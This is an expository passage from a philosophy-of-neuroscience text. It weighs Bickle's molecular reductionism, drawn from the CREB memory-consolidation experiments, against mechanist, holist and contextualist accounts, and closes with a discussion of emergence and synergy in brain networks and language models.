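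Bickle bases this view on a method he calls metascience. He reads a field's landmark papers and describes what the scientists did and what they said they had shown, whereas philosophers often decide first what a reduction must be and then ask whether a science provides any. His main example, the field of molecular and cellular cognition, began in 1992, when Alcino Silva, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues bred mice without the gene for one form of an enzyme called CaMKII. These mice learned poorly in the water maze, and synapses in their hippocampus strengthened less than usual after stimulation. Silva and Bickle later wrote that a strong case for a molecule's role combines observations of the molecule at work with experiments that reduce its activity and others that increase it.

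### From cyclic AMP to new proteins

Bickle's favorite case starts from a finding about drugs such as anisomycin, which briefly stop cells from making proteins. In 1984 Hasker Davis and Larry Squire reviewed many experiments with these drugs and concluded that treated animals could still learn and remember for a short time, but did not form long-term memories. Neuroscientists call the change from a short-lived memory to a lasting one consolidation. Because the drugs block the production of all proteins at once, these experiments could not show what makes a neuron start producing the ones needed for consolidation.

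Those proteins most likely act at the synapse. At most excitatory synapses in the hippocampus, the sending neuron releases glutamate, which binds to AMPA receptors on the receiving neuron. The receptors let in sodium ions, which push that neuron toward firing. After a burst of strong stimulation, the same amount of glutamate can have a larger effect. This is long-term potentiation, or LTP, which experimenters often measure in slices of hippocampus kept alive in a dish. LTP relies on proteins the cell already has for roughly the first hour, but its late phase requires the cell to make new ones.

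The signal for new proteins can start when dopamine (or serotonin, in sea slugs) binds to a receptor on the cell's surface. This activates an enzyme inside the cell that turns ATP into a small molecule called cyclic AMP. In protein kinase A (PKA), one set of subunits keeps the others inactive until cyclic AMP binds to it and releases them. The freed subunits act through further enzymes to attach a phosphate group to a protein called CREB (cyclic AMP response element-binding protein). CREB binds to short DNA sequences that control certain genes. With the phosphate attached, it can start the copying of those genes into RNA, which the cell uses to build proteins.

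If memories last because of this chain, breaking it at any link should have the same effect as anisomycin. The animal should learn normally and remember for an hour or so, but not the next day. The last steps of the chain are less clear. Strengthened synapses gain AMPA receptors, but as Bickle (2021) noted in *The first two decades of CREB-memory research*, nobody had shown that this requires CREB, and researchers did not agree on which of CREB's products matter.

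### Blocking CREB in slugs, flies and mice

The first direct evidence came from cultured neurons of the sea slug *Aplysia*. In 1990 Pramod Dash and colleagues in Eric Kandel's laboratory injected these neurons with short pieces of DNA carrying the sequence that CREB binds to. CREB-like proteins bound to the injected DNA instead of the cell's own genes. Serotonin still strengthened the synapses for a short time, but it no longer produced a long-term increase in their strength.

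The review *Cellular Signal Mechanisms of Reward-Related Plasticity in the Hippocampus* reports that, in behavioral experiments on fruit flies, a form of CREB that blocks the normal protein prevented memory formation, while an activating form improved long-term memory. But in 2004 Perazzona and colleagues found that the gene for the activating form carried a mutation that cut its protein short. Neither that gene nor a corrected version improved memory in their flies, although the blocking form still prevented long-term memory.

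The mouse experiment was possible partly because Silva happened to meet Günther Schütz at a conference. Schütz, who studied CREB in the liver, had bred mice that lacked two of the protein's main forms. In *Deficient long-term memory in mice with a targeted mutation*, Bourtchuladze, Frenguelli and colleagues (1994) tested these mice in the water maze and on fear conditioning, in which a mouse learns to freeze in a place or at a sound that it associates with a shock. Memory was normal 30 to 60 minutes after training, but long-term memory was severely impaired. In slices of the mutants' hippocampus, LTP began normally but was gone 90 minutes after stimulation.

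CREB can receive its phosphate group through at least four signaling pathways, so this result did not specifically implicate cyclic AMP. In *Genetic demonstration of a role for PKA in the late phase*, Abel, Nguyen and colleagues (1997) therefore blocked PKA, an earlier link in the cyclic AMP pathway. They gave mice extra copies of a gene for PKA's restraining subunit, with a control sequence that made the gene active mainly in the forebrain. LTP in these mice began to fade after 40 minutes and had nearly returned to baseline by 120 minutes. The mutants found the hidden platform about as quickly as normal mice, but when the experimenters removed it on day 15, the mutants spent less time searching where it had been.

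The contrast was sharper in fear conditioning, where the mutants could remember the place they had been shocked after a short delay but not after a long one. They remembered the sound that came before the shock normally at both delays. Memory for the place depends on the hippocampus, and memory for the sound depends on the nearby amygdala. Abel and colleagues suggested that the added gene might be less active in the amygdala, which would mean that the location of the molecular change determined which memory failed.

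Later work showed that adult mice can consolidate memories without CREB in the forebrain neurons thought to need it. In *Inducible forebrain-specific ablation of the transcription factor Creb during adulthood induces anxiety*, Vogt, Inta and colleagues (2014) bred mice in which a drug deletes part of the CREB gene from excitatory forebrain neurons. They gave the drug at 9 to 12 weeks of age and began testing at about five months. The mice were more anxious than normal ones, but they remembered where they had been shocked 24 hours earlier, and in the water maze they searched the correct quadrant for the missing platform. After exclusions, the water maze comparison included only eight normal mice and seven mutants, so it could have missed a modest deficit, though one as severe as that reported in 1994 would have been harder to miss.

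Vogt and colleagues also found that the gene for CREM, a close relative of CREB, had become more active in the hippocampus, and they suggest that CREM partly made up for the loss of CREB. Satoshi Kida and colleagues had earlier switched on a defective form of CREB instead, and this did prevent memory for the place of a shock from being consolidated. A defective protein of this kind can occupy the DNA sites that CREM would need, which may be why the two methods gave different results.

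These findings make it risky to call CREB the molecular switch for consolidation. *Molecular reduction*, an article on Bickle's case, goes further and concludes that his pathway is neither necessary nor sufficient for consolidation. Bickle can reply that the explanation should include CREM, and his later versions of ruthless reductionism already allow for a continuing search for causes. But the reason to add CREM is that it does the same job as CREB, which is to switch on the genes for a lasting change. Different molecules can do this job, which is a small instance of what philosophers call multiple realizability.

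### Which neurons join a memory

CREB also affects which neurons take part in a memory. In 2001 Sheena Josselyn and colleagues used a virus to add CREB genes to the lateral amygdala of rats. The rats remembered better that a tone predicted a shock, although the virus had entered only about 15% of the neurons there. Earlier recordings indicated that learning about one tone activates about 25% of these neurons. If extra CREB had no effect on whether a neuron joined the memory, fewer than 4% of the neurons (0.15 × 0.25) would have both had extra CREB and joined, and it was puzzling that so few could improve the memory.

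Josselyn, Jin-Hee Han and colleagues then tested in mice whether extra CREB biases the selection of neurons. They linked the added gene to one for a green fluorescent protein, which marked the cells that had received it. To find the cells active during recall, they looked for RNA from the gene *Arc*. This RNA appears in a neuron's nucleus shortly after strong activity. Neurons with extra CREB were three to four times as likely as their neighbors to contain the RNA. When the virus carried a mutated gene that interfered with CREB, the neurons that received it were one-twelfth as likely.

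A short calculation shows how much difference this makes. If 15% of the neurons have the added gene and are *r* times as likely as the rest to join a memory, their share of the memory's neurons is

0.15*r* / (0.15*r* + 0.85).

With no bias, *r* is 1 and the share is 15%. If *r* is 3, the share is about 35%, and if *r* is 4, it is about 41%. For the mutated gene, *r* is 1/12 and the share falls to about 1.4%.

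Two experiments published in 2009 interfered with the selected cells. Yu Zhou and colleagues combined the CREB gene with a gene for an insect receptor that quiets a neuron when a particular peptide binds to it. Mice that received the peptide before a test remembered the tone less well, but their memory was normal or recovered when they were tested without it. Han and colleagues used diphtheria toxin to kill the CREB-rich neurons after training, and the mice permanently lost the memory. Killing a similar number of randomly chosen neurons did not have this effect.

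These experiments, among the best on where a memory is stored, support a direct role for CREB less clearly than they support a role for the cells. By the time of the test, CREB had already influenced which neurons joined the memory, and Zhou and Han were manipulating those neurons as whole cells. CREB makes neurons more excitable, and Adelaide Yiu and colleagues found in 2014 that a neuron's relative excitability just before training determines whether it is recruited. They also biased recruitment by raising excitability without adding CREB. A ruthless reductionist can accept this, since Bickle counts events in single cells as low enough, but it means the most informative description of the cause was one level above the molecule.

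### What drops out of the explanation

Craver and Bechtel would put CREB at the lowest level of Craver's account of the mouse in the water maze, where it helps to explain only what happens one level up. Bickle skips the intermediate levels and argues that if changing CREB changes what the mouse remembers, and enough experiments of different kinds give consistent results, then the molecular pathway is a mechanism of memory itself.

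He accepts that circuits exist and help to explain other things. Research on circuits and psychology is also useful as a heuristic, because it suggests where to look for molecules and provides the behavioral tests. But once researchers have found the molecular pathway, he thinks that pathway and the anatomy that carries activity from the altered cells to the muscles are enough to explain the behavior in those tests.

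Bickle relies partly on how the papers are worded. Bourtchuladze and colleagues called CREB a component of memory consolidation, and Abel and colleagues offered a framework for understanding long-term memory in molecular terms. Neither group said that its molecule explained only the behavior of neurons, which in turn explained something else. Mechanists could answer that both groups left the intermediate steps unstated. Bickle replies that this attributes to the researchers claims they did not make, though he admits that published papers are a polished record of research and that his conclusions from them could be wrong.

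The wording seems too weak to support the conclusion. Scientists who write that smoking causes cancer rarely mention every event in the lungs, but they do not imply that the events they omit are irrelevant to an explanation. The CREB researchers also measured LTP in slices, which suggests that they thought something between the molecule and performance in the maze mattered. Bickle calls these measurements steps on the way to the behavioral result. That may describe the researchers' aims correctly, but their aims do not determine what the explanation has to contain.

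His own account of the profession suggests another reason for this omission. Molecular neuroscientists often work on medical campuses and apply to different funders than their colleagues who study circuits or cognition, and the *Journal of Neuroscience* assigns their papers to different editors. In a field divided this way, papers would seldom mention intermediate mechanisms even if everyone agreed that a complete explanation needed them.

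In *The mind reduced to molecules?*, Gottschling (2005) also thought Bickle had been hasty to claim that psychology had already been reduced to neuroscience. In *Replies*, Bickle (2005) responded in part by clarifying what he meant by the heuristic status of higher-level research.

### Memory linking and a picture without levels

Bickle changed his position as the experiments changed. In *New research tools suggest a "levels-less" image of the behaving organism* (2022), Bickle, De Sousa and Silva concede that experiments on one molecule at a time can miss important causes elsewhere in the system. Their example is a 2022 study by Yang Shen, Silva and colleagues of how the brain links two memories.

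Shen and colleagues let mice explore one box, A, for ten minutes and another, B, either 5 hours or several days later. Two days after the second visit, the mice received a shock in B. Mice that had seen the boxes 5 hours apart later froze as much in A as in B, although they had never been shocked in A. Mice that had seen them 7 days apart froze only in B. Neither group froze much in an unfamiliar box, so their fear was not a general fear of boxes.

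An earlier hypothesis attributed the time limit to neurons' excitability. Neurons that encode a memory have more active CREB for some hours and are easier to excite, so a second memory formed soon after the first tends to recruit many of the same cells. Recalling one memory can then bring back the other. Nobody knew whether the increased excitability wore off by itself or something ended it. Shen and colleagues suspected CCR5, a receptor known for its role in HIV infection, because it suppresses CREB's activity and makes neurons less excitable. They used a fluorescent label that forms only when the receptor is active and blue light is on, and found that CCR5 was highly active from 6 to 24 hours after learning, especially in the neurons that encoded the memory.

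They then shortened and lengthened the time limit. When they infused a molecule that activates CCR5 an hour before the visit to B, mice that would normally have linked the boxes did not, but they still feared B. Activating a light-sensitive version of the receptor also impaired linking. Mice without the CCR5 gene linked boxes they had seen 2 or 7 days apart.

Small microscopes on the mice's heads recorded calcium, a sign of neural activity, in more than 300 neurons per animal. In mice without CCR5, the two groups of active neurons overlapped at longer intervals between memories, as the hypothesis predicted. Infusing maraviroc, an HIV drug that blocks CCR5, into the hippocampus also restored linking in middle-aged mice, which normally fail to link memories 5 hours apart.

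This study leads Bickle and colleagues to picture the organism without levels. They draw molecules, cells and behavior as concentric circles, all parts of one system of interacting causes. If an experimenter deleted CCR5 from a mouse, which should extend linking, but also silenced neurons so that the two memories could not overlap, linking would presumably fail. On a view with levels, a change to a circuit has blocked the effect of a change to a molecule, and philosophers have to explain how causes can act downward from a higher level to a lower one. In the new picture, the experimenter has changed two things in the same system, and there are no levels whose reduction could be disputed.

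The picture removes a puzzle about causation but leaves the question of explanation open. A receptor is still part of a neuron, which is part of a group of neurons, and the concentric circles show this containment as clearly as Craver's diagram does. Shen's explanation of linking also depends on the overlap between two groups of neurons. If we leave out the overlap, we know that CCR5 limits linking but not why these two memories are linked and no others. Bickle had written a year earlier that molecular explanations make it unnecessary to mention networks, but the study he and his coauthors praised is more satisfying because it mentions them.

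### Circuits, contents and the levels between

The same molecule can help explain different things. CREB has functions in the liver, and Vogt and colleagues note that it also alters sensitivity to drugs of abuse in one part of the brain and helps reset the daily clock. Its effect on behavior depends on which cell it is in and what that cell is connected to. Bickle can account for this because his explanations include the anatomical route from the altered neurons to the muscles. But that route is the kind of organization that mechanists say a list of molecules leaves out. By including it, he gives up the strongest reading of his slogan, that molecules suffice. The remaining dispute is whether a wiring diagram is enough or whether we must also describe what the circuits do.

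This is harder to avoid when we try to explain what an animal remembers. Suppose we train one mouse to fear a high tone and another to fear a low one. Both memories recruit CREB-rich neurons, and deleting CREB may prevent either memory from lasting. The level of CREB can therefore help to explain why a mouse still freezes the next day, but not why it freezes at the high tone. To explain the response to the high tone, we need to know which neurons that tone excites and how they came to drive freezing. Critics have made a similar point about muscle proteins. Animals cannot walk without actin and myosin, which would pass most of Bickle's tests as mechanisms of walking, but these proteins do not explain where an animal is going.

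Bickle can limit his claim to consolidation, the difference between remembering after an hour and remembering after a day. The scientists he discusses tested this phenomenon, and intact and altered mice differ in this respect. The CREB experiments therefore explain something about consolidation, but they do not show that molecules explain memory in the broader sense, which includes what an animal has learned and how it uses it.

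Bechtel thinks researchers also need the intermediate levels because those who consider only one molecule tend to credit it with too much. Geneticists did this when they found a gene that affected a trait and treated it as the gene for the trait, though other genes and the environment often turned out to matter as well. The changing results for CREB fit this warning. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2008), in *From Reduction Back to Higher Levels*, still count the discovery of genes and proteins as a gain, with memory consolidation as one example. Their mechanistic reduction uses those discoveries to explain what the next larger parts do. Craver adds that researchers use higher levels to identify which molecular details are relevant, since a neuron contains countless reactions that have nothing to do with the memory in question. Bickle's experiments also rely on a higher level, because psychologists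 supplied the distinction between short-term and long-term memory that CREB was supposed to explain.

In their review essay *Ruthless reductionism*, Looren de Jong and Schouten (2005) objected that Bickle leaves philosophers little to do beyond describing laboratory results. They also thought his science was out of date. Experiments on reconsolidation had shown that recalling a memory can make it vulnerable to disruption again, and Looren de Jong and Schouten argued that psychological theory had guided this work. Bickle answered that the new findings were less revolutionary than they supposed. Conceding the point about psychology's influence would not have hurt his position much, because he already allows psychology to guide research.

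Looren de Jong's pluralism is a deeper challenge. He expects the sciences of mind and brain to remain a patchwork of partial explanations, some linking genes to anatomy and others linking brain activity to psychological functions, with none replacing the rest. On this view, a link between a gene and a behavior is real knowledge but only partly explains the behavior. Bickle now accepts much of this about scientific practice. He sees no reason for all neuroscientists to integrate their results in the same way, and he agrees with Bechtel that some of them work as mechanists. But if reductionist and mechanist practices both succeed, a philosopher who derives standards of explanation from practice cannot use one to show that the other's explanations are only heuristics.

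### What counts as a molecule in an artificial network

A kind of operation that a language model or its training repeats everywhere is a better counterpart to CREB than a single weight or arithmetic step. Single weights and steps resemble molecules in being the smallest items in the model. But CREB is a kind of molecule with copies in every neuron, and the experiments changed it in many cells at once, while a weight usually has one place in the network.

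Updating the weights is one such operation. If an engineer stops the updates, the model can still use the text in front of it, but it keeps nothing for the next text. Short-term memory survives and new long-term memories do not form, much as in Bourtchuladze's mice. Mixing information between words is another such operation. If we set the output of every attention head to zero, no information passes between words, so the model gives the same probabilities for the next word after "The plumber melted the lead" and "The singer took the lead", as long as "lead" has the same position in both.

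Both interventions meet Bickle's standard. The first explains why a model with fixed weights does not remember yesterday's conversation unless someone supplies the text again. The second shows that the model needs attention to use earlier words. But the model depends on the same two operations to process any other sentence, so they don't explain how it gets from a plumber to a metal in this one.

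Studying single weights doesn't fill the gap. A researcher who changed the weights of a seven-billion-weight model one at a time, at one test per second, would need about 220 years to test one sentence. The calculation behind gradient descent is much faster. In one pass, it gives the effect of a tiny change to each weight on the model's behavior, measured here by the probability of "pipes". Engineers calculate such effects constantly during training, but they do not learn from them how a model processes the sentence.

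A few weights do have large effects. In 2024 Mengxia Yu and colleagues found that removing a single weight from some language models destroyed their ability to produce coherent text. This is useful to anyone who wants to compress a model by deleting or rounding its weights. But damage that affects nearly everything a model writes explains little about how it handles plumbers, for the same reason that myosin explains little about where an animal is going.

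Artificial networks also offer a test of the levels-less picture. Bickle and colleagues look forward to a time when researchers can observe and manipulate every component of a brain on the timescale at which it works. Researchers can already do this with artificial networks, and many of them still look for larger parts. A complete record of one run shows what every weight contributed to the answer about the plumber. It doesn't show which contributions would stay the same if the sentence were about a roofer, and a researcher needs to know that before she can say what the model does with the word "lead".

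## The case that cognition does not divide into parts with fixed functions

Bickle and his mechanist critics disagree about which parts of the brain explain behavior, but they all expect a part to do something definite that experiments can reveal. Holists think instead that what a part does depends so much on everything around it that it has no fixed function to discover.

The computer scientist Oliver Selfridge drew a shape halfway between an H and an A and put it in the middle of two words. People easily read the words as "THE" and "CAT", although the middle letters are identical. They use the word to identify the letter, as well as using the letters to identify the word. A part of the brain that identified letters and passed on the result, without feedback from later stages, could not do this.

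### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the holist case in 1995 with a steam engine. The engine should turn at a constant speed even when the load or the steam pressure changes, so something has to keep adjusting the valve that lets in the steam. A computer program could do this in steps:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel and compare it with the desired speed.
2. If they differ, measure the steam pressure and calculate how much it should change.
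3. Calculate how far to move the valve, and move it.
4. Start again.

We could give each operation to a separate component, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett would call a homunculus, a little agent with one job. The components would pass each other symbols that stand for speeds and pressures.

James Watt's centrifugal governor has no such steps. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle that carries two weighted arms on hinges. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and a linkage closes the valve a little. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens. The angle θ between the arms and the vertical follows the equation

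θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′,

where θ′ and θ″ are the velocity and acceleration of the angle, ω is the engine's speed, n the gearing between engine and spindle, g the strength of gravity, l the length of the arms, and r the friction in the hinges. The first term is the outward push from the rotation and the second is the pull of gravity. The arms come to rest when the two balance, which happens at cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). Arms half a meter long would settle at about 44 degrees if the spindle turned 50 times a minute, and at about 60 degrees if it turned 60 times. But the angle also changes the speed, through the valve, while the speed is changing the angle.

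Van Gelder concluded that any division of this process into separate operations would be arbitrary, so the governor has no components that each perform one. He also denied that the angle represents the speed, because the two continuously affect each other and he thought "representing" too simple a description of that relationship. If cognition works like the governor, cognitive scientists should write equations for the brain, the body and their surroundings together, instead of looking for components with subtasks.

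Bechtel replied that the governor does have components with different jobs. The valve controls the steam, the flywheel turns at a speed that depends on the steam, and the arms turn that speed into an angle that the linkage can use. These jobs explain why Watt included the arms, which the equation alone doesn't. Bechtel agreed that the jobs do not match the steps of the program. For example, nothing in the governor compares the actual speed with a desired one. He took this as a warning against assuming that the brain's parts perform the operations we would list from analyzing a task in advance.

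Van Gelder's own mathematics supports this reply. The equation for the arms treats the engine's speed as a given number, as if someone had disconnected the arms from the valve, and a second equation describes how the speed responds to the valve. Each equation holds whether or not the loop is closed, which is the kind of modularity that White thinks decomposition requires. We have to combine the two equations to find out whether the engine will settle at a steady speed or, with too little friction, keep speeding up and slowing down. Continuous mutual influence therefore makes recomposition necessary but doesn't prevent decomposition. A governor is a very easy case, though, since it has only a few parts and Watt chose them.

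### Reciprocal causation and the map of the visual cortex

In 1997, the psychologists Guy van Orden and Kenneth Paap made a similar argument against the methods of brain research. In a passage that Bechtel quotes in *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, they wrote that every component "contributes to every behavior of the whole system". They argued that causes run in both directions throughout the brain, so no behavior has its cause in a single place.

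If this is right, researchers cannot find the part of the brain responsible for reading by scanning people while they read, scanning them again while they look at meaningless shapes, and subtracting the second image from the first. This method works only if adding a task does not change the rest of the brain's activity.

Van Orden also criticized double dissociations, in which one kind of damage impairs task A but not B and another impairs B but not A. Some people with brain damage can read aloud a nonsense word such as "rint" but pronounce "pint" to rhyme with "mint". Others read "pint" correctly but fail at "rint". Many psychologists inferred that readers have one route for looking up whole words and another for converting letters into sounds. Van Orden objected that this inference assumes separate effects have separate causes. He added that perfectly selective damage is hard to find, and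 that researchers can respond to every failure by looking for a purer case. Bechtel accepts both points as warnings. In 1996 David Plaut and colleagues produced double dissociations in a single artificial network, so these patterns alone don't establish entirely separate pathways.

He rejects the conclusion because van Orden considers only two extremes, fully isolated modules and a system in which everything does everything. The macaque visual system, as mapped by Felleman and Van Essen, falls between them, since its areas are densely connected but still specialized. Its backward connections also start and end in different layers of the cortex from its forward ones, which suggests that they have a distinct function and don't simply blend all the areas together.

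How the connections in a network are arranged matters as well as how many there are. A network's clustering is the share of pairs of a node's neighbors that are connected to each other, averaged over all nodes. Its path length is the average number of links on the shortest route between two nodes. In a ring of 1,000 nodes, each connected to its ten nearest neighbors, clustering is two-thirds and path length is about 50 links. If the same number of links join nodes at random, path length falls to about three links and clustering to about 1%. In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz showed that replacing only a few of a ring's local links with random ones is enough to make its routes short while keeping most of its clustering. They called the result a small-world network.

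Olaf Sporns and Jonathan Zwi found both clusters and short routes in Felleman and Van Essen's map in 2004. Bechtel interprets this to mean that clusters can specialize, while short routes let activity elsewhere change what the clusters do. He concedes that such a brain is not "nearly decomposable" in Simon's sense, since outside influences can reach a cluster quickly and be quite specific.

The map alone can't settle the dispute, because anatomy shows only that specialization is possible. Recordings from single cells show that some specialization occurs. Van Orden's statement may be literally true, since almost any area can reach almost any other in a few steps. But parts that all contribute to a behavior can contribute very different things in very different amounts.

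### Explaining schizophrenia by the shape of a network

In *After the Philosophy of Mind*, Chemero and Silberstein (2008) list dynamical explanation as an alternative to two kinds of mechanistic explanation. Their 2013 paper gives counterexamples to mechanistic explanation, including schizophrenia and autism, understood as disorders of the brain's connectivity. They hold that such cases violate decomposition and localization "on any non-trivial construal of these concepts".

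A 2008 study by Yong Liu and colleagues shows what such an explanation might look like. They scanned 31 people with schizophrenia and 31 healthy people at rest, divided each brain into 90 regions, and counted two regions as connected if their activity rose and fell together closely enough. The healthy people's networks had small-world properties, which include strong clustering. These properties were disrupted in the patients, and the changes correlated with how long a patient had been ill. If the disruption explains some of the symptoms, the explanation lies in the pattern of the whole network rather than in the failure of a region that performs some mental operation. Many different local changes could produce the same loss of clustering.

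*Network Organization in Health and Disease* (2013) presents graph theory, the mathematics behind these measures, as a tool for studying how the parts of a mechanism are organized. This description seems to fit the schizophrenia study. Liu and colleagues had to divide the brain before they could measure anything, and they found the changes in particular regions of the prefrontal, parietal and temporal lobes. They don't show that the altered network causes the symptoms, since the illness or its treatment could change both. But they also don't identify the operation that any of the 90 regions performs. They use structural decomposition without functional decomposition, as Bechtel and Richardson did in their chapter on networks.

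In a follow-up to Silberstein and Chemero, Silberstein argues that mechanists cannot escape the counterexamples by dropping decomposition and localization from their definition of mechanistic explanation, because their view would then be too broad to be interesting. A mechanistic explanation was supposed to show how parts make up a whole, and one that doesn't is hard to distinguish from any other causal explanation.

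His alternative is "contextual emergence", which he illustrates with a fluid heated from below. If the temperature difference is small, heat passes upward and the fluid stays still. Above a certain difference, the fluid circulates in regular rolls. The container and the temperature difference produce this order. The rolls then govern how the fluid inside them moves, and they cancel out small disturbances.

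The example shows that what a part does can depend on the whole, but not that the laws governing the part depend on it. Physicists derive the rolls from equations for how each small parcel of fluid responds to the pressure, temperature and friction around it, and the same equations hold when the fluid is still. To get the stronger conclusion, holists would need a system whose parts follow different laws in different contexts, in ways nobody can trace to other parts.

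### Functions that vary with context

Starburst amacrine cells in the retina come closer to what holists need. Each branch of such a cell responds best to motion away from the cell's center. In 2014 Jinseop Kim and colleagues proposed that this preference comes from the wiring. They found that in the mouse retina, cells with delayed signals tend to connect near the starburst cell's center, and those with faster signals farther out.

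Suppose the slow signal takes 50 milliseconds longer to arrive than the fast one, and a spot of light takes 50 milliseconds to travel between the two kinds of connection. A spot moving outward triggers the slow signal first, so both signals arrive together. A spot moving inward triggers the fast signal first, so they arrive 100 milliseconds apart. The branch therefore responds more strongly to outward movement, but a biologist who studied only the branch would not learn why. In *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain*, Anderson uses these cells to argue that the usual account, in which a thing's components explain what it does, is too narrow for neuroscience. He still counts the explanation as mechanistic, which is reasonable because it specifies what each kind of cell contributes.

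Bechtel broadens the account in a similar way with what he calls dynamic mechanistic explanation. Researchers first assign operations to parts as if the parts worked independently and in sequence. They then describe the parts with variables and write equations for how each variable changes, including terms for effects from anywhere else in the mechanism. For example, lesions, recordings and electrical stimulation indicate that area MT in the visual cortex helps to detect motion. But MT's activity also depends on rhythms from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. When cells in the thalamus oscillate at about 10 cycles per second, they relay information to and from the cortex. When they slow to about 6, they draw cortical cells into the rhythms of drowsiness and early sleep. The claim that MT detects motion is therefore a first approximation, which researchers correct with the equations.

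This approach can also explain some of the variability that van Orden thought researchers were wrong to dismiss as noise. In a 2007 study by Michael Fox and colleagues, people repeatedly pressed a button in a scanner, and spontaneous fluctuations in their motor areas accounted for much of the variation in how hard they pressed. Van Orden was right that the variation mattered, but researchers could trace much of it to activity in particular areas.

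In *Getting over Atomism*, Daniel Burnston goes further and gives up fixed functions. He says that holists refute only "atomism", the view that a part's function can be specified with little reference to the surrounding system and that explanation runs only from such parts to the whole. On his contextualist view, a brain is decomposable if researchers can say what each part does in a given context and if different areas change in different ways as the context changes.

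MT is also his main example. About 94% of its cells respond to both motion and depth (how far away something is), and the two responses are statistically independent. Electrical stimulation of MT can change an animal's judgments of either. Because the same cells respond to both, researchers can't solve the problem by splitting MT into a motion area and a depth area. They can still distinguish MT from neighboring areas, whose responses vary in other ways.

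If the function of a brain part changes with context, the brain needs some way to select the right function at the right time. Burnston discusses one possibility, in which cells fire at the same rate for a light and a dark stimulus but at different points in a slow background rhythm. Another area sensitive to this timing could tell the two stimuli apart. In *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems* (2022), Burnston argues that reduction can allow for context in general, as long as researchers can find the mechanisms by which context changes what a part does.

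Silberstein objects that mechanists who make such concessions are describing contextual emergence in their own vocabulary. He would be right if every new situation required a new list of functions, because such a list would predict nothing. Contextualism is more useful when a function holds across a range of situations. For example, MT represents depth in both still and moving scenes, so a researcher can predict how it will respond to a scene nobody has tested. Researchers have to determine how many such ranges there are, and how wide they are, for each area. Burnston cites a 2010 review of imaging studies by Michael Anderson, which found that an average cortical area takes part in nine types of task. That is too many for a catalog of one function per area, but it doesn't make the areas interchangeable.

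### What "more than the sum of its parts" can mean

Holists often call a system like this emergent, but the word has several meanings. Strong emergence would require laws of nature that apply to wholes and do not follow from the laws for their parts, and few philosophers now defend it. Weaker versions require only that the organization of the whole matters to what it does. Burnston notes that these versions risk including too much, since even five stones in a box have a property, being five in number, that no single stone has.

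The post *Emergence in the brain, Part I*, based on Luiz Pessoa's 2022 book *The Entangled Brain*, offers neuroscientists a definition of emergence. A circuit's function is emergent if the functions researchers found by studying its regions separately do not approximate it well. For example, an animal gradually stops fearing a light when shocks no longer follow it. Researchers might know what each region involved does on its own and still not work out that together the regions enable the animal to unlearn the fear. Emergence in this sense depends partly on what the researchers measured, and might disappear if they studied the same regions under more varied conditions.

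In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose a criterion that researchers can calculate. Under this criterion, a system is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters to the task, meaning information available only from several parts taken together.

A staircase light with a switch at the top and another at the bottom is a simple example of synergy. Flipping either switch turns the light on or off. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, we can't tell from one switch's position whether the light is on, but we can tell from both. Together the positions provide one bit of information, the amount we gain from seeing the result of a fair coin toss. All of it is synergistic, because neither position provides any of it alone. Parts can also carry redundant information, which is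 available from either one, and unique information, which is available from only one.

For two parts X1 and X2 and an outcome Y, these amounts must satisfy three equations:

- information from X1 = redundant + unique to X1
- information from X2 = redundant + unique to X2
- information from both = redundant + unique to X1 + unique to X2 + synergistic

There are four unknowns, so researchers need another rule. A common one sets the redundant information equal to the smaller of the two amounts that the parts provide alone. With this rule, two switches give the following results in bits:

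| Outcome | From X1 | From X2 | From both | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The switches always match, and the light is on when they are up | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent switches; the light is on only if both are up | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Independent switches; the light is on if exactly one is up | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
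| Independent switches; the outcome is a written record of both positions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is odd because the record merely lists two unrelated facts, yet the rule assigns it one bit of redundancy and one of synergy. Other rules would assign one unique bit to each switch. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that no rule is best for every purpose and that this one may be unsuitable in some settings, though it still gives an upper limit on redundancy there. The equations imply that overestimating redundancy also overestimates synergy by the same amount, so a finding of emergence can depend on the rule.

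Emergence can also concern how a system changes. Riedl and Rosas describe a test for a property V of the whole, such as the average activity of its parts. The score is the information that V now gives about V later, minus the information that each part now gives about V later. Suppose two units take new random values at every step, but stay equal if they start equal and stay different if they start different. Let V be whether they are equal. If both starts are equally likely, V predicts itself perfectly and neither unit alone predicts it, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. But if two units always share one value that never changes, and V is that value, the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because the test subtracts the same bit twice. A positive score indicates synergy, but a negative score does not rule it out.

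Riedl applied such tests to groups of ten AI agents. Each agent chose a whole number, and the group tried to make the numbers add up to a hidden target, with only "too high" or "too low" as feedback. Riedl found synergy, and therefore emergence in this sense, but synergy alone did not predict which groups succeeded. Groups did better when their members both took different roles and aligned with the common goal.

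In human-AI pairs, Riedl and Rosas also count it as synergy when the AI merely prompts a person to use knowledge she already had. This follows from their definition, since she did not show that knowledge when answering alone. Synergy in their sense therefore need not involve anything new.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded the size of each attention head's output as a language model processed text, then calculated synergy for every pair of heads. Heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, while redundancy dominated in the early and late layers. Networks with random weights did not show this pattern, so it must come from training. Removing synergistic heads also damaged performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones. These findings give good reason to think that the measure captures a real difference between heads. However, the size of an output shows how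 strongly a head acts, not what information it adds, so the results are little evidence of what the heads do together.

Even a clear finding of synergy would not support the holist conclusion. All the information in the staircase example is synergistic, but an electrician can explain the light completely by describing two switches and the wires between them, as long as she studies the switches together. Synergy also depends on how we describe the parts. If we record whether the switches match, instead of the position of each, one variable carries the whole bit and the synergy disappears. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that their theory does not determine whether the parts of a language model are its units, its heads or its layers, so a researcher has to justify that choice some other way before interpreting the result.

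## The case for explaining above the level of parts

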